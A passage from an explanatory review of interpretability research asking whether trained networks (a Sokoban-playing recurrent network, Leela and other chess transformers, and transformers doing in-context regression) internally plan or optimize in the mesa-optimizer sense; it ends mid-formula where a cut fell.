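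The waiting test can also fail to detect a plan. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained both DRC and a network without memory. They could read future box moves from the memoryless network's activity about as well as from DRC's. The memoryless network computes its plan from scratch at every move, so waiting cannot help it.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, made the waiting test more specific. They built levels in which the obvious first push is a mistake. A box stands next to a target at the mouth of a corridor, and pushing it onto the target shuts the player out of the corridor, which contains another box and target. DRC solved at least half the levels without extra time when the corridor was two squares long, but needed three extra steps to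 do so when it was 14 squares long. The longer the corridor, the more time it needed, as if information had to travel from the far end to the mouth. This still doesn't show that the network compared plans.

### Reading the plan

Bush and colleagues count a system as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them. To look for plans, they trained probes to read two things about each square of the board: the direction from which the player will next step onto it, if ever, and the direction in which the player will next push a box off it, if ever.

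Each probe received only the network's 32 numbers for that square in one layer. The researchers scored the probes on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalizes both false alarms and misses. For box pushes, the probe on the best layer scored between 0.91 and 0.93 for all four directions. A probe given only the square's contents scored 0 for three directions and 0.31 for the fourth. The network had therefore computed information about its future moves that was not available from the square's contents alone.

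When Bush and colleagues drew the probes' outputs as arrows on the board, the arrows usually joined into routes from boxes to targets. They redrew the arrows after each update to watch the routes form. Some grew forward from a box and others backward from a target until they met, and several grew at once.

This resembles *bidirectional search*, in which a program works from the starting point and the goal at the same time. If each end gains one square per update, a ten-square route is complete after five updates instead of ten. Sokoban suits the method because both ends of each route are visible before the first move. DRC updates every square at once, so it can extend many routes in parallel, whereas an ordinary search program extends one possibility at a time.

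The network also revised its routes. In one level, it first planned to push a box along a short route through a corridor, which would have cut the player off from another box and target. A few updates later, it replaced this with a longer route that worked. In other levels, it first sent two boxes to the same target and then redirected one of them. The network found a way around when the researchers added a wall across a planned route, but when they removed a wall to open a shortcut, it switched to the shortcut in only some levels.

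The network even drew routes on boards with no player. This is hard to explain if the arrows only reflect where the player usually goes next. It makes more sense if the network has a general process for connecting boxes to targets.

These examples come from levels that Bush and colleagues designed to make the routes easy to see, so they don't show how often each kind of revision happens. The researchers also measured how well the plans predicted what the network later did, using 1,000 episodes in which it had to wait for five steps. On average, the predictions improved steadily during the wait.

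### Writing in a different plan

To find out whether the network uses these plans, Bush and colleagues changed them. They built 200 levels in which the player could reach the boxes by a short path or a long one. Left alone, the network took the short path. The researchers then edited its memory at selected squares:

new activity = old activity + the probe's pattern for the desired answer

The researchers added the pattern for "the player will never step here" to the short path, and the pattern for stepping onto a square to only the first square of the long path. The network filled in the rest of the long path and solved the level that way in 90 to 99 per cent of cases, depending on the layer edited. Random patterns of similar size worked in about 30 per cent. In 200 similar levels with a short and a long route for a box, the edits worked in 56 to 81 per cent of cases, compared with 4 to 32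 per cent for random patterns.

Edits could also replace thinking time. The network solved none of another 200 levels, each with a trap at the mouth of a corridor, unless it could wait before moving. Adding a single correct arrow, such as one for the player entering the corridor, let it solve levels it otherwise failed.

On ordinary hard levels the effect was weaker. Taufeeque and colleagues managed to change the direction of the next box push in 49 per cent of cases, and the player's own path in only 7 per cent. One reason the box edits often failed is that many of the requested pushes would have left a box stuck, and the network tended not to make them. When the researchers counted a success if any of the three alternative directions worked, the figure for boxes rose to 82.5 per cent. The network also usually returned to a better plan once they stopped editing. It seems to plan mainly where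 the boxes should go, and to work out the player's path from that.

Planning appeared early in training. Bush and colleagues saved a copy of their network after every million training steps for the first 50 million. The copies whose plans the probes could read most clearly also gained most from five extra steps of thinking. Many abilities improve together early in training, so this correlation would be weak evidence by itself, but it agrees with the results of the edits.

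At the start of a level, DRC sometimes walks in a small loop without touching a box, although every step reduces its reward. The network apparently learned to use these loops as extra time to plan, though they would look like mistakes to an observer who judged each step by its immediate reward. Taufeeque and colleagues found that its plan improved about 60 per cent faster per step during the loops than at comparable moments elsewhere. Making the network wait six steps before its first move removed about three quarters of the early loops. They also trained versions with a smaller penalty for standing still than for walking, and these replaced many of the loops with waiting.

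### How the circuit works

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, returned to the network from the 2024 study and traced much of the planning process through its weights, without needing probes. Each layer stores 32 numbers per square, and each of these forms a *channel*, a map of one quantity across the board. Of the 96 channels in the three layers, 59 hold paths. For example, a strong value at a square in a "box right" channel means a box on that square will go right.

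To check this, the researchers erased what the path channels had carried over from the previous step, and the share of levels the network solved fell by 58 per cent. Erasing the other 37 channels reduced it by only 10.5 per cent, while erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels reduced it by 41 per cent. Some path channels hold moves for the next ten steps or so, and others hold later moves. This lets the network plan for two boxes to cross the same square in different directions at different times.

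A route begins when the weights that process the board put activity in the path channels next to boxes and targets. Small grids of weights called *kernels* then extend it. One kind copies activity to the next square in the same direction, and a weaker kind lets the route turn a corner, so routes tend to run straight until something stops them. Separate kernels extend routes forward from boxes and backward from targets. The kernels contain a simple world model because they encode which square a box reaches when it moves in a given direction.

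Walls produce negative activity, which stops a route from running through them. When a route reaches a dead end, the kernels also carry this negative activity back along it. The route fades, and another direction can take over at the last fork. In one level, a route grew upwards from a fork, turned right and hit a wall. It then faded back towards the fork, and a different branch led to the solution. When Taufeeque and colleagues forced the values at the wall to be positive, the network planned to push the box through it. They repeated this change at many points where a route was about to fade. The route survived in 85 per cent of cases in the channels for distant moves, and in 49 per cent in the channels for imminent moves.

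If two directions remain possible at a square, each suppresses the other. A simplified version with invented weights shows how this turns a slight lead into a decision. Let a and b be the activity for "down" and "right" at the same square, and update them together:

new a = 1.5a − 0.5b

new b = 1.5b − 0.5a

The two values start at 0.60 and 0.55, and the gap between them doubles at every update. After four updates they are 0.975 and 0.175, and after five the weaker one is negative. In the real network, the researchers removed the connections through which two such directions suppress each other, and both routes stayed active.

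Finally, a few channels extract the next step from the player's path and pass it to the stage that chooses the move. Editing the last of these channels changed the move as intended in 99.7 per cent of cases. Taufeeque and colleagues found path channels, extending kernels and mutual suppression in four more networks they had trained from different random starting weights.

### Does it meet the definition of an optimizer?

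In the circuit study, Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that DRC is a mesa-optimizer. A year earlier, a group with several of the same members had concluded, with low confidence, that DRC does not search by generating several plans and choosing the one with the highest value. They had looked for a separate value for each plan and found none. The thinking time DRC needed for a level also did not match the amount of work A\*, a standard search algorithm, needed to solve it.

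The two conclusions are closer than they seem, because the later study describes a competition between routes, not between complete solutions to a level. Selection is the best-supported part of the definition. Researchers have identified the connections that make the network select one route over another, and removing them stops it from choosing.

There is also good evidence that the network has several candidates, if a route for one box counts as a candidate. Two routes for the same box can be active at once, and the network can drop one and develop another. But neither study shows two complete solutions represented at the same time. A complete solution also needs a workable order of pushes, and the circuit study does not explain how the network decides when to switch from one box to another.

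DRC evaluates plans in a limited way. When a route hits a wall, its representation in the network weakens before the player has moved anything, so DRC can reject the route without trying it, which a swimming bacterium cannot do. DRC also revises its plan when two boxes share a target, which suggests that it checks for other problems, although the circuit for that is less clear.

It is harder to say whether the network represents an objective. One of its outputs predicts future reward, but the training program uses that output, and the network does not use it to choose moves. Taufeeque and colleagues propose that the strength of activity in the path channels serves as the score. Targets raise it, obstacles lower it, and the network follows the route with stronger activity.

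Their own experiment shows that this score only loosely matches the training reward, which falls with every extra step. They gave the network two partly drawn routes for one box, one 13 squares long and the other seven, each with two squares left. The network chose the longer route, whose activity reached the end more strongly. When the longer route had three squares left and the shorter one two, it chose the shorter. The score does not include length, but DRC usually prefers short routes because they connect sooner. This difference from the training reward does little harm in Sokoban.

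One could describe the network as having the objective "connect each box to a target", or as following a rule for growing routes that evaluates some of them along the way. Hubinger and colleagues require an explicitly represented objective but don't say how explicit it must be. If the strength of a route counts as an explicit representation, DRC is a small, specialized optimizer that searches over routes. If an objective has to be something the network could apply to any proposed plan, the evidence doesn't establish that DRC has one. The evidence would be stronger if researchers could edit one part of the network so that it treated a new kind of square as a target, and its routes, revisions and choices all changed to match.

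### Larger boards and other tasks

The process works on some boards larger than those in training. DRC's final stage accepts only boards of the original size, so Taufeeque and colleagues replaced it with simple probes and tested the network on puzzles from public collections. It solved 64 of 484 levels that were larger in both dimensions, compared with 221 of 486 that were no larger than the training boards. In long zigzag corridors, it succeeded on boards up to 15 by 15 but failed on boards of 16 by 16 or larger, however much time it had.

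The circuit study explains this failure. Activity fades as a route grows, and training on small boards had made the kernels only strong enough for small boards. When the researchers multiplied the weights that maintain and extend routes by 1.2, the network solved zigzags up to 25 by 25. A much larger increase made its plans unstable. Some other failures remain unexplained, such as why moving the player one square or slightly changing an obstacle's shape can change the network's plan.

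There is less evidence of learned planning in other tasks. Guez and colleagues' design also did well on several other grid puzzles and some Atari games, but good scores don't reveal the mechanism. Bush and colleagues report signs of planning in a simplified version of Pac-Man and in a Sokoban network of a different design. They leave open whether an ordinary network can learn to plan in all kinds of environments.

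The circuit depends heavily on how well the network's structure matches the puzzle. DRC's memory has a place for every square, its kernels pass information between neighbouring squares, and boxes move one square at a time. A chess network that looks ahead would need a different mechanism, because a bishop can cross the board in one move.

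## Chess networks: strong play without outside search

In chess, unlike Sokoban, an opponent tries to spoil every plan. A typical position has about 30 legal moves, so two moves by each side allow some 810,000 sequences. The strongest engines use a search program to examine such sequences, usually guided by a neural network. Some of these networks play very well without the search program, which raises the question of whether they look ahead on their own.

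### How an engine combines a network with search

Leela Chess Zero (Leela) is an open-source engine that follows the design of DeepMind's AlphaZero. Its network takes in a position and outputs a *policy*, which gives a probability for each legal move, and a *value*, which predicts the result of the game. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) describes how the search program uses both. The program follows a sequence of moves on an imaginary board until it reaches a new position, runs the network there, and uses the predicted result to update its estimate of the moves that led there. It repeats this many times, trying a move more often if the policy favours it or if its results have been good.

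AlphaZero's rule is to try the move with the highest score, where

score = Q + cP√N / (1 + n)

Q is the average result the move has produced, P is its policy probability, n is the number of times the program has tried it, N is the total number of tries for all moves, and c is a constant. Suppose c is 1 and the program has tried a quiet move nine times and a queen sacrifice once. The quiet move has a probability of 0.6 and an average result of 0.5, so it scores 0.69. The sacrifice has a probability of 0.1, but its single try gave 0.8, so it scores 0.96 and the program tries it next. Search can therefore correct a policy that gives a good move too low a probability. When the search ends, the program plays the move it has tried most often.

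In single-pass play, the engine runs the network once on the current position and plays the move with the highest policy probability, without any search outside the network. Any lookahead must therefore happen within that one pass through a fixed number of layers.

### Imitating a search engine

In *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, to imitate Stockfish 16, then the strongest public chess engine. A transformer's *attention heads* copy information between different parts of the input. The researchers took 10 million games from the website Lichess and had Stockfish spend a twentieth of a second on each legal move in every position, estimating the chance of winning after that move. This produced about 15 billion training examples.

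The largest network had 270 million weights. Given a position and a legal move, it predicts Stockfish's estimate for that move. A simple program plays by running the network on each legal move and picking the one with the highest prediction. The paper's title means that nothing outside the network follows sequences of moves. The complete system still searches in the sense used here, but only one move deep.

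Ruoss and colleagues compared their network with AlphaZero and Stockfish in a tournament and on 10,000 puzzles:

| Player | Tournament rating | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, policy only | 1620 | 61.0% |
| AlphaZero, value only | 1853 | 82.1% |
| Transformer | 2299 | 93.5% |
| AlphaZero with search | 2502 | 95.8% |
| Stockfish 16 | 2706 | 99.1% |

On this scale, a player rated 400 points above another should score about ten times as many points as the other. Search therefore made AlphaZero far stronger, and the transformer closed much of that gap without search.

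The transformer reached a rating of 2895, which is grandmaster level, in fast games against people on Lichess. The rating doesn't come entirely from the network, because Stockfish chose some of the moves in positions that were already won. The network often gave several winning moves nearly the same score, so it could switch between winning plans without finishing the game. When its top five moves all scored above 99 per cent and Stockfish agreed, the program therefore played Stockfish's choice among them. Against other programs on Lichess, the rating was only 2299, perhaps partly because programs seldom resign and punish tactical mistakes differently.

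Ruoss and colleagues conclude that training can compress a good approximation of a search algorithm into a network that does no explicit search. A later version of the paper calls this "amortized planning", because most of the computation for planning happens before the game. Stockfish's calculations for the training data would have taken about 24 years on a single processor.

### What playing strength shows

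The transformer had not simply memorized its answers, since only 1.33 per cent of the puzzle positions appeared in its training data. But a system can match the results of a search without searching, as the divide-by-four program does in the counter game. The transformer may likewise have learned to recognize good moves from the position alone.

Ruoss and colleagues also varied the number of layers in a smaller network while keeping its total number of weights constant. It solved 62 per cent of puzzles with two layers and 81 per cent with eight, but did no better with 16. More layers would help a network follow a line of play further, but they would also help it recognize more complicated patterns, so this result doesn't settle the question either.

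Changing the game should be a harder test. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, trained a similar network to name Stockfish's best move in a single pass, then entered it in tournaments against five weakened versions of Stockfish. It came third of six in ordinary chess and fifth in Chess960, which has the same rules but shuffles the pieces behind the pawns at the start, although more than 99 per cent of its Chess960 moves were legal. Against opponents on Lichess, its ratings in the two games were nearly the same, 1550 and 1571. The researchers suggest this may be because people, like the network, rely on familiar patterns and openings, whereas Stockfish searches the same way whatever the starting position.

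The poor result in Chess960 fits a network that relies on patterns from ordinary chess, but a network that looked ahead could also do worse if it used such patterns to evaluate future positions. Mészáros and colleagues also tested a more extreme variant called Horde, in which White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black wins by capturing everything. The network came last, but it had not been given the new rules, so a network that searched for checkmate would also have pursued the wrong goal.

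### Signs of look-ahead in Leela

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied the internal activations of Leela's network, a 15-layer transformer whose policy alone reaches a rating above 2600 on Lichess. The network has separate activations for each of the 64 squares, and it scores a move using only the final activations at the squares where the piece starts and lands. The researchers guessed that it might also store information about future moves at the squares those moves involve.

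"Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network" tests Leela on positions where pattern recognition was unlikely to be enough. The researchers started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with a single winning move, and discarded those that a smaller, weaker version of Leela could solve. They also discarded puzzles that Leela itself failed, because they wouldn't know which line of play to look for. This left about 22,500. In one, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. The rook's move is the third in the sequence, so if Leela looks ahead, h4 should affect its choice of the first move.

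To test this, Jenner and colleagues slightly altered each position so that Leela's preferred move changed but the weaker network's output barely did. They ran Leela on the original position and replaced the activity at one square, in one layer, with the activity from the altered position. They measured the effect on the log odds of the correct move:

log odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

where p is the move's probability. Replacing the activity at the third move's landing square in the tenth layer lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to take a probability from 50 per cent to 13 per cent. Apart from the altered square and the first move's landing square, even the most influential of the other squares in each puzzle lowered them by only 0.55 on average, which would take 50 per cent to 37 per cent.

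The second line of evidence comes from the attention heads. One head in the twelfth layer often carries information back from the third move's landing square to the first move's. Each head has 4,096 connections, one for each pair of squares. Cutting this one connection lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles, and had a much larger effect than cutting the head's other 4,095 together. Other heads link squares that a knight, bishop or rook could move between. When the researchers blocked the relevant piece's heads from carrying information out of the third move's landing square, the log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60 per cent of the puzzles they tested. The network seems to use these heads to work out what the piece could do after it arrives.

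Finally, Jenner and colleagues trained a probe to read the third move from the network's activity. It was right 92 per cent of the time, compared with 15 per cent for a probe trained on a network with random weights. The other experiments show that the network also uses information at the same squares.

These results come from a narrow set of positions. In 83 per cent of the selected puzzles, the opponent's reply landed on the same square as the first move, usually because the player had sacrificed a piece there. The effects were weaker in the other puzzles. Leela may choose most of its ordinary moves without looking ahead.

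A commenter on Jenner's 2024 post about the paper, also titled *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, suggested that the network might instead recognize patterns that span several moves. For example, it might learn that a knight move to g6 is often good when the enemy king is on h8, another piece covers the king's escape square and a rook can reach the h-file. The rook's landing square would be part of the pattern, so changing the activity there would affect the network's output even if it never worked through the moves in order.

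Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found some evidence for a more general process. The head that carries information back from the third move also carries it back from the fifth when the later moves have a similar arrangement. This reuse would be less likely if the network had a separate pattern for each combination. Probes could also decode the seventh move slightly better than chance. But Cruz says the experiments can't definitively separate planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

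### Right moves that disappear

Leela also misses some short checkmates, which might suggest that it doesn't look ahead even one move. Sandmann and colleagues tested this by taking the network's activity after each layer and passing it straight to the final stage that chooses a move, skipping the layers in between. Early layers tended to produce captures, and later ones produced more complicated moves. In many puzzles, a middle layer produced the right move but the complete network played something else.

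The researchers selected such positions with the same filters Jenner and colleagues had used. To ensure that the network could handle the rest of the solution, they also required it to give each of the player's later moves a probability above 50 per cent once the earlier moves had been played. This left 8,648 positions, compared with 23,601 that met the original filters and that the network solved. Nearly half of the 8,648 led to checkmate, about half of those in two moves. The correct move was usually a check or a capture, and 87 per cent of the solutions involved a sacrifice. In 68 per cent of cases, the network played a quiet move instead.

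Sandmann and colleagues repeated the tests for look-ahead on these positions and found the same signs, with somewhat smaller effects. The third move's landing square was unusually important, and probes could read the third move up to 79 per cent of the time, compared with 90 per cent in solved puzzles. Cutting the single connection between the third and first moves' landing squares lowered the log odds of the right move by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of positions. A wrong move therefore doesn't show that a network failed to look ahead, because later layers can override what the look-ahead contributed.

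It is less certain that look-ahead found the right move in all 8,648 positions. Middle layers often rank checks and captures highly, and puzzle solutions are often checks or captures, so a layer could rank the right move first for that reason alone. The researchers took the positions where they had found look-ahead and the right move still ranked first just before the last layer. In 30 per cent of these, cutting the connection meant that the right move no longer ranked first. In the others, the network may have used other connections, or recognized the move without looking ahead.

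The researchers also ran the network on the position after the correct move and on the position after the move it had chosen instead. In 97.0 per cent of cases, its value output predicted a better result after the correct move. A program that compared the two predictions would therefore nearly always have picked the correct one of the two moves, but the policy chooses its move before the network has evaluated either position.

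Why does the right move disappear? Sandmann and colleagues suspected a learned preference for safe play. They measured it with simple formulas from an older version of Stockfish that score features such as king safety and threats. For each feature, the network's preference is

preference = Σ p(m) × (score after move m − score before)

where p(m) is the probability the network gives to move m. If a network gives 0.7 to a move that improves king safety by 20 points and 0.3 to one that reduces it by 10, its preference for king safety is 11. The late layers favoured protecting the player's own king and reducing the opponent's threats more than the earlier layers did.

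The researchers then changed the activity near the end of the network so that it put less weight on the opponent's threats. With this change, the network played the right move in 71.7 per cent of the 8,648 positions. Random changes of the same kind had much less effect. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the best version of the change let the network solve 519 more puzzles, but it failed 129 that it had solved before.

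This is good evidence that a preference for safety contributes to the mistakes. But with the change, the network also solved 34 per cent of the general puzzles that no layer had solved, so the change did more than restore moves the network had already found. Since most of the missed solutions involve sacrifices, reducing the preference for safety should help even when no earlier layer had found the solution. The preference is also useful elsewhere. In tournaments between versions of the network, the complete network had a rating of 2268, compared with 1670 for a version without the last layer's calculations.

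Leela's policy learns to predict how often the search program would try each move. When Sandmann and colleagues ran that search on the 8,648 positions, an average of 93 per cent of its tries went to the right move, so the mistakes do not come from a badly chosen training target. These positions were probably absent from the network's training data, and it seems to have applied a preference that works well in ordinary games but not in these positions.

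Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, found a similar mistake in a newer version of Leela. In one position, the network gave a probability of 29 per cent to a move that delivered immediate checkmate and 36 per cent to a pawn capture. When the researchers removed a signal that represented one of the player's own pawns, the probability of the mating move rose to 91 per cent. They traced the mating move's low probability to the network giving too much weight to defence, although they based this on a detailed study of one position.

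### One line or several

A network can look ahead along one line of play without comparing it with others. In his post, Jenner describes a network that follows a single promising line and, if the line turns out badly, plays a move that usually seems safe instead. He suspects that Leela sometimes compares several lines, but his and his colleagues' experiments did not test this.

Cruz studied 609 puzzles in which Leela gave two different first moves a probability of about one half each. Disrupting the activity at the third move's landing square in one line often made the network more likely to choose the other line. The network therefore seems to use information about the future of both lines at once. However, the probabilities of all moves must add up to one, so weakening one line automatically favours the other. The network may assess each line separately and compare them only at the end,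 when it picks the move with the highest probability.

Lin and colleagues also found that the network handles rival moves largely separately. They broke its calculations into many simpler components and listed the 100 that most affected each of the two leading moves. The two lists shared about 13 components on average, fewer when the network strongly preferred one move and more when it was undecided. The lists would probably differ even without look-ahead, because the network scores each move from the squares where it starts and ends. Cruz's result is therefore better evidence for comparison, because it concerns moves that come later in each line.

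There is strong evidence that Leela uses information about future moves in some difficult positions, and moderate evidence that it can do this for two lines at once. Nobody has shown that it explores a broad tree of possible moves the way a search program does. Researchers also haven't traced how Leela selects one line over another, although they have done this for routes in the Sokoban network.

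The policy also probably lacks an objective in the sense that Hubinger and colleagues require. Jenner thinks it unlikely that Leela contains a compact representation of its goal that someone could replace with another. The value output doesn't seem to be such an objective, because the policy doesn't reliably choose the move that leads to the higher value, as the 8,648 positions show. The complete engine, however, is an optimizer whether or not the network inside it is one, because its search program tries several moves, scores them by their predicted results and plays the one it has tried most.

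## Transformers that fit a regression inside one forward pass

Fitting a line to data is a good task for finding out whether a trained network optimizes internally, because the answer has a known formula and several standard methods reach it step by step. Researchers can compare the network's calculations with these. They can't do the same for Leela, because chess has no formula for the best move.

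In the simplest version, a transformer receives pairs of numbers (x, y) that follow the rule y = wx, then a new x, and has to predict the matching y. The slope w differs from one sequence to the next, so the network has to infer it from the examples. It does this in one *forward pass*, a single run through its layers, without changing its own weights. Researchers call this *in-context learning*. In most experiments, x is a list of numbers, and the rule has one coefficient for each number.

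The standard answer is the slope with the smallest squared error on the examples, known as the least-squares slope. For the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4), it is

w = Σxy / Σx² = 10 / 5 = 2

*In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task using transformer* (2026) notes that trained transformers perform about as well as least squares, so their predictions are close to the optimum of an explicit objective. But a network could reach that optimum by calculating the least-squares slope directly as a quotient, without comparing candidate slopes.

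### One layer, one step

Gradient descent can find the same slope by repeating this step from a first guess:

new w = w − (η/N) Σ (wxᵢ − yᵢ)xᵢ

where N is the number of examples and η sets the size of the step. With the same two examples, a first guess of 0 and η = 0.2, the slope goes to 1, then 1.5, then 1.75. If the new x is 3, the prediction after one step is also 3, halfway to the right answer of 6.

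von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, showed that one attention layer can do the same. They used linear attention, which leaves out a rescaling step of ordinary attention, and set the layer's weights by hand. The layer multiplies the new x by each example's x, multiplies the result by that example's y, and adds up the products:

prediction = 0.1 × [2 × (1 × 3) + 4 × (2 × 3)] = 3

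The layer does not compute the slope as a separate number. It also subtracts from each example's y the part the first step predicts, which leaves the examples (1, 1) and (2, 2). A second layer of the same kind then adds 0.1 × (3 + 12) = 1.5 to the prediction. This brings the total to 4.5, the same prediction that a slope of 1.5 gives at x = 3.

To see whether training produces such a layer, the researchers trained a one-layer network on problems with ten coefficients and ten examples. After a correction for scale, its weights matched the hand-built ones, and averaging the two sets gave a network that worked equally well. On inputs larger than those in training, the trained network's error grew just as gradient descent's did. Gradient descent fails on such inputs because the same step size overshoots. If every x and y in the example doubles, the step leads to a slope of 4. *One Step of Gradient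 Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) helps to explain the match by proving that a one-layer linear network can do no better on such problems than take one gradient step.

The evidence about this layer is unusually strong, but a single step is barely a search, because the layer calculates one weighted sum and never tests a second slope. Von Oswald and colleagues call their trained transformers mesa-optimizers, which stretches the definition in this case.

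### Several layers

Deeper networks are better candidates, since each layer can improve on the previous layer's answer. Von Oswald and colleagues trained networks with two and five layers that beat the same number of plain gradient steps. The networks matched a variant that also transforms the x values at each step, which speeds up progress when the data vary much more in some directions than in others. This match was less direct than for one layer, because the researchers tuned ten extra settings to make the variant fit the five-layer network, and averaging the trained and hand-built weights now made the predictions worse.

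von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, moved closer to the way language models learn. They trained networks to predict the next item in a sequence, where each item was a list of numbers and a hidden rule, new for every sequence, turned each item into the next. Nothing in the data marked which items were inputs and which were answers. The first layer learned to copy each item alongside its successor, which turns the sequence into a set of examples, and later layers could then fit a rule to them.

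The researchers could check those later layers more closely in some networks than in others. For one linear layer, they compared weights and found an almost exact match with a gradient step. A six-layer linear network was so regular that 16 numbers could replace the 3,200 in each attention head, but they couldn't translate the resulting formula exactly into their hand-built algorithm. For ordinary seven-layer transformers, they relied on probes and error curves. The probes predicted the next item more accurately from later layers. As the sequence grew longer, the network's error fell almost exactly as it did for seven steps of the hand-built algorithm, which they had tuned for accuracy and not to imitate the network. This is good evidence of gradual improvement but weaker evidence for a particular method, because other fast methods would produce similar curves.

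Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, argue that deep transformers improve too fast for gradient descent. They compare them with iterative Newton's method, which starts with a guess M for 1/Σx² and corrects it:

new M = 2M − M²Σx²

The slope is then M × Σxy. If both methods start from a slope of 1 in the example with two points, they proceed as follows:

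| Further steps | Gradient descent | Iterative Newton |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 1.75 | 1.875 |
| 3 | 1.875 | 1.992 |
| 4 | 1.938 | 1.99997 |

Fu and colleagues trained a 12-layer transformer on regression problems with 20 coefficients and read a prediction from every layer. Each middle layer improved the prediction about as much as three Newton steps, and some layers as much as hundreds of gradient steps. In a harder test, the data varied ten times as much in some directions as in others. Gradient descent then needed 2,000 steps, while the transformer still did about as well as 21 Newton steps.

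Another method of similar speed also fits their results, so Fu and colleagues don't claim that the network runs Newton's method itself. They prove that a transformer with k + 8 layers can carry out k Newton steps. That design would complete only four steps in 12 layers, so the trained network must work differently. The two accounts are also closer than they first appear, because both groups found that deep networks outpace plain gradient descent, and Fu and colleagues note that a variant of gradient descent can imitate Newton's method.

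Other results raise doubts about whether a trained transformer contains a general method. If every y is ten times as large, gradient descent's predictions also grow tenfold, so its squared error grows a hundredfold. *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models* (2025) reports that scaling the numbers tenfold multiplied a 12-layer transformer's squared error by a hundred million. *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent* (2026) describes an earlier finding that inputs designed to fool one transformer work poorly against classical algorithms, and even against transformers trained from different random starting weights. The networks may therefore reach similar answers in different ways.

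*In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task* (2026) calls the evidence that training leads transformers to implement gradient descent "still unclear". It describes a hand-built transformer that calculates the least-squares answer directly, but a trained network did not fully match that design.

### Known tasks and new ones

A transformer might also identify which of its training tasks the examples resemble, without fitting a regression to them. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) tested for this behaviourally in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*. They trained a network on a limited number of different rules, then tested it on new ones.

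Suppose training included only the slopes 1 and 4, and the network now sees (1, 2) and (2, 4). The best predictor for the training tasks averages the two known slopes, giving more weight to the one that fits the examples better. Here nearly all the weight goes to 1, so for a new x of 3 it predicts 3. Ridge regression, a version of least squares that allows for noise, can arrive at any slope:

w = Σxy / (Σx² + σ²) = 10 / 5.25 = 1.90

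where σ², the variance of the noise, is 0.25. It predicts 5.7, close to the correct 6. Each method gives the Bayesian answer, the best prediction given what is likely in advance, but the first expects only the training tasks and the second expects slopes of every size.

The main experiments used eight coefficients and up to 16 examples. With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer behaved like the predictor restricted to those tasks and did badly on new ones. With more tasks, it began to handle new ones better than that predictor could. The effect of extra training on the same tasks changed between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks. Below this threshold, extra training made the transformer more like the restricted predictor. Above it, extra training made the transformer more like ridge regression, even though the restricted predictor would have had a better training score.

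The threshold was lower for a smaller network, between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks. In another comparison, the threshold roughly doubled each time the number of coefficients doubled, from 8 to 16 to 32. Raventós and colleagues also tested rules halfway between pairs of training rules. On these, a network trained on 32 tasks did much worse than ridge regression, but one trained on 32,768 tasks did as well as ridge regression.

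Above the threshold, then, the network does more than retrieve a known rule. The experiment does not show how it finds a new one, because gradient descent, Newton's method and a direct formula can all lead to the ridge answer. A learned mapping from examples to predictions could also approximate that answer without improving it step by step. The threshold fits the toy model of Hubinger and colleagues in that varied training led to a general procedure instead of task-specific solutions. However, the general procedure in their model is a search, and the network's need not be.

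*When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) finds that the breadth of the training tasks matters as well as their number. Networks handled rules unlike any in training only when the training rules covered a wide enough range of directions. The threshold was an angle of about 120 degrees, regardless of the number of layers. General ability may also be temporary. According to *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* (2026), a model trained on diverse tasks learns the general solution first but eventually replaces it with a specialized one, and greater diversity delays the switch. Raventós and colleagues saw no such reversal when they trained small networks four times as long, but even longer training might have produced one.

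### Language models with and without a solver

These networks trained on little except regression or similar sequences, whereas language models learn from ordinary text. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, point out that a transformer's ability to simulate gradient descent does not show that a real language model does so. If LLaMA-7B, an early open language model, used the hand-built weights of von Oswald and colleagues, more than 99.99 per cent of the entries in some of its matrices would be zero. The actual matrices have far fewer values near zero.

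Shen and colleagues gave LLaMA-7B a few labelled examples, such as news articles with their topics, and compared its predictions with those of a copy they had trained on the same examples by gradient descent. The two models assigned different probabilities to possible next words. Reordering the examples changed the in-context predictions, whereas gradient descent that uses all the examples at each step gives the same result in any order. Gradient descent that uses one example at a time does depend on order, but less than the in-context predictions did.

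This is strong evidence against exact equivalence with ordinary gradient descent on the whole model. It is weaker evidence against internal optimization in general, because the model might run a different algorithm or adjust a small internal model that the researchers did not identify. They tested only a few likely parts of the network and acknowledge they could not test them all.

With MesaNet, researchers know that a language model solves regressions because they built the solver in. von Oswald, Scherrer and colleagues (2025), in *MesaNet*, replaced attention with a layer that fits a linear rule to all the text so far, each time it processes a word or part of a word. In the one-slope example, the layer would keep two running totals, Σxy = 10 and Σx² = 5, and calculate

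prediction = Σxy / (Σx² + λ) × new x

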